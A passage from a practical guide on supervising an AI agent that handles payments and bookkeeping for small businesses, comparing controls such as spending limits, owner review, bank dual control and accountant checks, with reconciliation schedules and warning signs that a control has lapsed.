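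The SRA requires the bank statement, the cash book and the clients' ledgers to be reconciled at least every five weeks. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Monthly Reconciliations Required* sets a similar monthly rule for Iowa lawyers and describes skipped reconciliations as a key contributor to losing track of clients' money.

The agent can prepare the reconciliation, but the solicitor should look at each client's balance. If the agent records a £5,000 payment for one client in another client's ledger, the three totals in the reconciliation will still agree. If the second client had only £3,000, the ledger will show a balance of minus £2,000, and the solicitor can find the mistake. If the second client had £50,000, the balance would still be positive, so the solicitor also needs to compare some payments with the clients' files.

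The agent should have no power to withdraw clients' money. Having the solicitor approve withdrawals by email would not be enough, because the SRA does not consider email approval secure. The solicitor could also use a third-party managed account, in which another company holds the money. Like the freelancer, the solicitor would then avoid the largest risk by giving up the access that creates it.

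### The five controls compared

The costs below are for the online shop.

| Control | What it catches best | Independence | Speed | Yearly cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Large, fast losses and payments to unlisted accounts | High for the agent's mistakes, none for the owner's | Immediate | Almost nothing after setup | The owner raises a limit and forgets to lower it |
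| Owner's review | Duplicates, wrong amounts and missing goods | Good for the agent's mistakes, poor for the owner's | One day to one month | $600–1,900 of time | The owner stops reading closely |
| Second AI | Mismatches between the invoice, order and delivery record | Partial, because models share mistakes | Before payment, if payments wait 48 hours | Usage fees, plus about $500 of time on held payments | It repeats the first agent's misreading |
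| Bank, with dual control | Payments by a thief with one stolen login | High against theft, if the logins are on separate devices | Before payment | Any bank fees, plus delays | One person keeps both logins on one computer |
| Accountant | Wrong instructions, bookkeeping errors and some dishonesty by the owner | Highest, if they use outside records | Weeks to over a year | $2,400 in the example, often more | They check only what the owner put on the list |

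### A schedule for each business

The Universities of Wisconsin's *Simple Internal Control Checklist for Small Business Owners* recommends a daily cash reconciliation by someone other than the cashier and a monthly review of bank statements. When an agent makes the payments, the owner can do the reconciliation.

| When | Online shop | Freelancer | Solicitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | Read the bank's alert and report any unknown debit | Read each draft before sending it | Approve each withdrawal and make sure yesterday's transactions are in the ledger |
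| Every week | Do the Monday check, then top up the payments account | Nothing extra | Look for clients' balances below zero |
| Every month | Reconcile the accounts, then test the limits and alerts | Compare invoices with money received, and remove the agent's access to finished jobs | Do the three-way reconciliation and question any difference |
| Every year | Restore a backup as a test, and recalculate the cap and the cost of each control | Review everything the agent can access | Get the accountant's report and fix the problems it identifies |

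The owner should also plan for absences. If the shop's owner ignores the alerts during a two-week vacation, the exposure rises from $2,000 to $28,000. Before leaving, the owner could lower the cap, schedule the important bills, or ask someone else to read the alerts.

### Signs that a control has lapsed

In a one-person business, nobody else will notice a missed check, so the owner should keep a dated log of checks. The Law Society of Alberta's *Monthly Reconciliation of Trust Accounts* similarly requires law firms to keep the dates they prepared and reviewed each reconciliation. The log should include any questions the owner raised and the answers.

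The following signs suggest that a control has stopped working. The last four are based on the SRA's guidance for accountants:

- The agent has made payments for several days, but no alert has arrived.
- The bank accepts a test payment that it should refuse.
- A limit that the owner raised for one payment is still higher the next day.
- The same unexplained difference appears in two monthly reconciliations in a row.
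- Transactions regularly reach the ledger more than five working days late.
- An item has been in the "unexplained" account for more than 30 working days.
- The log has many check marks but no questions.

An owner who sees one of these signs should let the agent prepare payments but not send them until the owner has fixed the control and caught up on the missed checks. The catch-up should start from the last check the owner completed properly, because a fault could have begun any time since.
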